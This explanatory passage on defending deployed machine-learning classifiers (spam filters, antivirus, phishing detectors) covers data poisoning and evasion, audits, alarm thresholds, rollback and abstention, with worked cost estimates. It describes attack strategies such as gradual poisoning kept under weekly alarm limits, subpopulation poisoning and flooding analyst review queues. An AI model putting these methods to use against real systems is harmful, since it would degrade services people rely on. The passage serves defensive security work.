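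The model also suits evasion better than poisoning. It assumes that an attack harms only the share p of predictions that the attacker touches, but a poisoned model can get anyone's input wrong. Raff and colleagues dismiss poisoning as too unlikely, but that rating is their own judgment. Among the eight cases they examine, they found no poisoning by an attacker without inside knowledge. They left out Tay because people manipulated it by hand. The eight cases also don't include the attack on Microsoft's antivirus system or the attempts on Gmail, which both show that outsiders do try to poison systems that learn from what the public submits.

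Few attacks may be known also because some organizations don't recognize an attack when it happens. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models.

Still, Microsoft's recovery supports the broader advice. The company changed how its system generated signatures and asked for proof of where samples came from, rather than building a robust model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), a study of deployed systems with millions of users, similarly finds that algorithmic defenses have done little for security in practice, because real deployments often violate the assumptions those defenses make.

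Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also expect the need for robustness to grow as ordinary security improves and attackers run out of easier methods. They recommend random audits partly because an audit gives an upper bound on p. If experts check 300 random predictions and find no attack, p is probably below 1%, as long as the experts would recognize an attack.

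### When mass errors go unnoticed

Mass errors are usually easier to notice than a single wrong output because almost any sample contains some of them. An audit of 200 random messages out of 100,000 has a 0.2% chance of including the one important message a filter got wrong, but it will contain about 20 extra errors if an attack adds ten percentage points to the error rate. Vassilev and colleagues likewise expect standard performance measures to reveal most availability poisoning. Customers also notice mass errors, and Microsoft learned in 2013 that something was wrong when many of them called about their printers.

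A gradual attack can avoid detection. Suppose an operator retrains a model every week and raises an alarm if its error rate is more than one percentage point above the previous week's. An attacker who adds half a point a week never triggers the alarm, and after 20 weeks the error rate has risen from 2% to 12%. An operator who compared each new model with the original would notice in the third week. But harmless changes in the data also build up over time, so comparing with an old model produces more false alarms.

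Detectors in industrial plants are exposed to this kind of attack because operators often retrain them on recent sensor readings to keep up with changes in the equipment. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which an attacker imitates the signals of faulty sensors during retraining, so the detector learns to accept them and later misses a real attack.

Errors confined to one group are also easy to miss, as with the poisoned sound classifier that mistook nearly all trucks for cars while its overall accuracy stayed the same. In a subpopulation attack, the attacker poisons the training data to corrupt a model's answers for everyone who shares certain features. The number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the group's size, so a small group requires few. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that no defense can prevent such attacks in general. Measuring the error rate of each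 class separately helps only if the attacker targets a group that the operator measures.

Late labels can hide even a large attack until the correct answers arrive, and estimates that need no labels are easier to mislead.

### Before release

An operator's first safeguard is a trusted set of labeled examples, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset. It contains both known attacks and normal content, and a new model has to classify these examples accurately before the operator deploys it. If a fault affects 1% of a class, a set with 300 examples of that class has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected example.

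The operator has to protect this set from the attacker. Raff and colleagues suggest cryptographically signing each example together with its label, so that any later change to either is obvious. Signing doesn't help if the attacker alters an example before it is signed or gets a job as a labeler, but he can then affect only new data.

No trusted set covers everything on users' computers. Microsoft already used large lists of clean files to catch false positives, but the three bad signatures still got through. Sharov says Dr.Web also has false positives because nobody can "gather all the clean files in the world".

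The operator should therefore also compare the new model with the old one on real traffic. In what engineers call a dark launch, both models process the same inputs, but only the old model's answers take effect. The two error rates can differ only through inputs on which the models disagree, so

E_new ≤ E_old + share of inputs on which they disagree

If the new and old models disagree on 1% of messages, the operator knows without any labels that the new model's error rate on that traffic is at most one percentage point higher than the old one's. To find out which model is right more often, people need to label only a sample of the disagreements. The comparison doesn't detect errors that both models make, so a gradual attack may still go unnoticed unless the operator also compares the new model with a much older one.

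### Alarm limits

Once the model is live, the operator has to decide how many errors should trigger an alarm. Suppose people check 200 legitimate messages a day and the filter normally blocks 2% of legitimate mail, so they find four errors on an average day. If the alarm goes off at ten or more errors in a day, chance alone will trigger it about once every four and a half months. An attack that raises the false positive rate to 5% will trigger the alarm after about two days on average, but one that raises the rate only to 3% will take about 12 days. A lower threshold would catch the smaller attack sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

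### Rollback, retraining and fallback

After an alarm, the quickest way to fix a poisoned model is usually to roll back to a version from before the attack began, if the operator has kept one. Bursztein advises having controls ready to delay or halt processing while engineers look for the fault, and practicing the response in advance. Rolling back doesn't help if the attacker is altering other people's inputs, because the old model will receive the altered inputs too.

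The old model also becomes less useful as the mail changes, so the operator eventually has to retrain. If he retrains on the same data, the fault will come back. He can return to a version of the data from before the attack and add newer examples only after checking them, for instance with RONI, the defense that tests each new message's effect on the filter. Vassilev and colleagues also describe "poison forensics", which traces a model's errors back to the training examples that caused them.

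Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. If a filter trains on a million reports and accepts no more than ten per user, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to control 1% of the reports. This makes poisoning more expensive but doesn't prevent it, since criminals trade accounts in bulk, partly because such limits are so common.

Microsoft changed its vetting after the 2013 attack. Its system began trying to recognize crafted clean files and used a narrower type of signature for them, which Microsoft tightened to require an exact match by a stronger method. Batchelder and Jia also began monitoring customer reports for anomalies, and proposed that companies sharing samples attest to where they got them.

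If no earlier model is safe to use, the operator needs a fallback that doesn't rely on a model. A mail provider could deliver everything except messages from a short list of blocked senders, and a bank could have staff review large payments and approve small ones automatically. These fallbacks are less accurate or slower than a working model, so the operator should find out in advance how much traffic they can handle.

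### The cost of a slow response

As in Zahálka's estimate for Trainwreck, the damage from an attack depends on both its size and its duration:

extra errors = (detection delay + rollback time) × extra errors per hour

Suppose a mail provider receives 10,000 legitimate messages an hour and its filter normally blocks 2% of them. Poisoning raises this to 22%, which adds 2,000 errors an hour. If operators learn of the problem from complaints after six hours and take another two to roll back the filter, it wrongly blocks 16,000 extra messages. Detecting the attack in one hour would reduce this to 6,000, while cutting the rollback time to half an hour would reduce it only to 13,000.

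The times are realistic. Batchelder told Reuters that he needed about six hours to work out why Microsoft's software was blocking the printer program, and Microsoft had released corrections within eight hours. If the errors were spread evenly over those eight hours, each hour of delay affected at least 25,000 more customers.

After a rollback, the provider still makes extra errors if the old model is worse than the new one was before the attack. If the old model blocks 3% of legitimate mail, the provider makes 100 extra errors an hour until it has retrained. Over three days, that adds 7,200 errors to the 16,000.

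A small attack can do more damage than a large one if it takes longer to detect. An attack that raises the false positive rate from 2% to 3% causes 100 extra errors an hour. If the daily audit takes 12 days to detect it and rollback takes two hours, the attack causes 29,000 extra errors, nearly twice as many as the attack that blocked more than a fifth of the mail.

### Refusing suspicious inputs

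An operator can also limit wrong answers by letting the model abstain (give no answer) when its confidence is low or the input looks altered. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as abstaining, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%.

Letting a model abstain also gives the attacker a second way to deny service. He can cause a refusal just by making an input look suspicious, for which crude noise may be enough, whereas to cause a wrong answer he has to push the input across the boundary between two classes without making it look suspicious. Suppose he can alter other people's inputs, and his best attack on a model without abstention causes an error 20% of the time. If each error does 10 units of harm, each altered input does 2 on average. If the model can abstain, and noise makes it refuse 95% of altered inputs at 1 unit of harm each, the average falls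 to 0.95. Abstention then roughly halves the harm, but the share of affected users who get no useful answer rises from 20% to 95%. If each refusal does 3 units of harm because the user urgently needs an answer, the average is 2.85, which is worse than without abstention.

An attacker who can alter only his own inputs can get only those inputs refused, but if the system passes refused inputs to people, he can also use up their time. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, mostly made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. If each case takes two minutes, reviewing all 4,600 takes about 153 hours, and an attacker could double that by submitting another 4,600 pages that the detector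 cannot classify confidently.

Once the analysts fall behind, the operator must decide what to do with the cases they can't review. If the system lets them through, the attacker can hide real phishing pages among them. If it blocks them, the owners of legitimate pages lose service, and if it holds them, those owners have to wait. The operator can reduce the problem by limiting how many uncertain cases each sender can add to the queue, but an attacker with many accounts can get around this limit.
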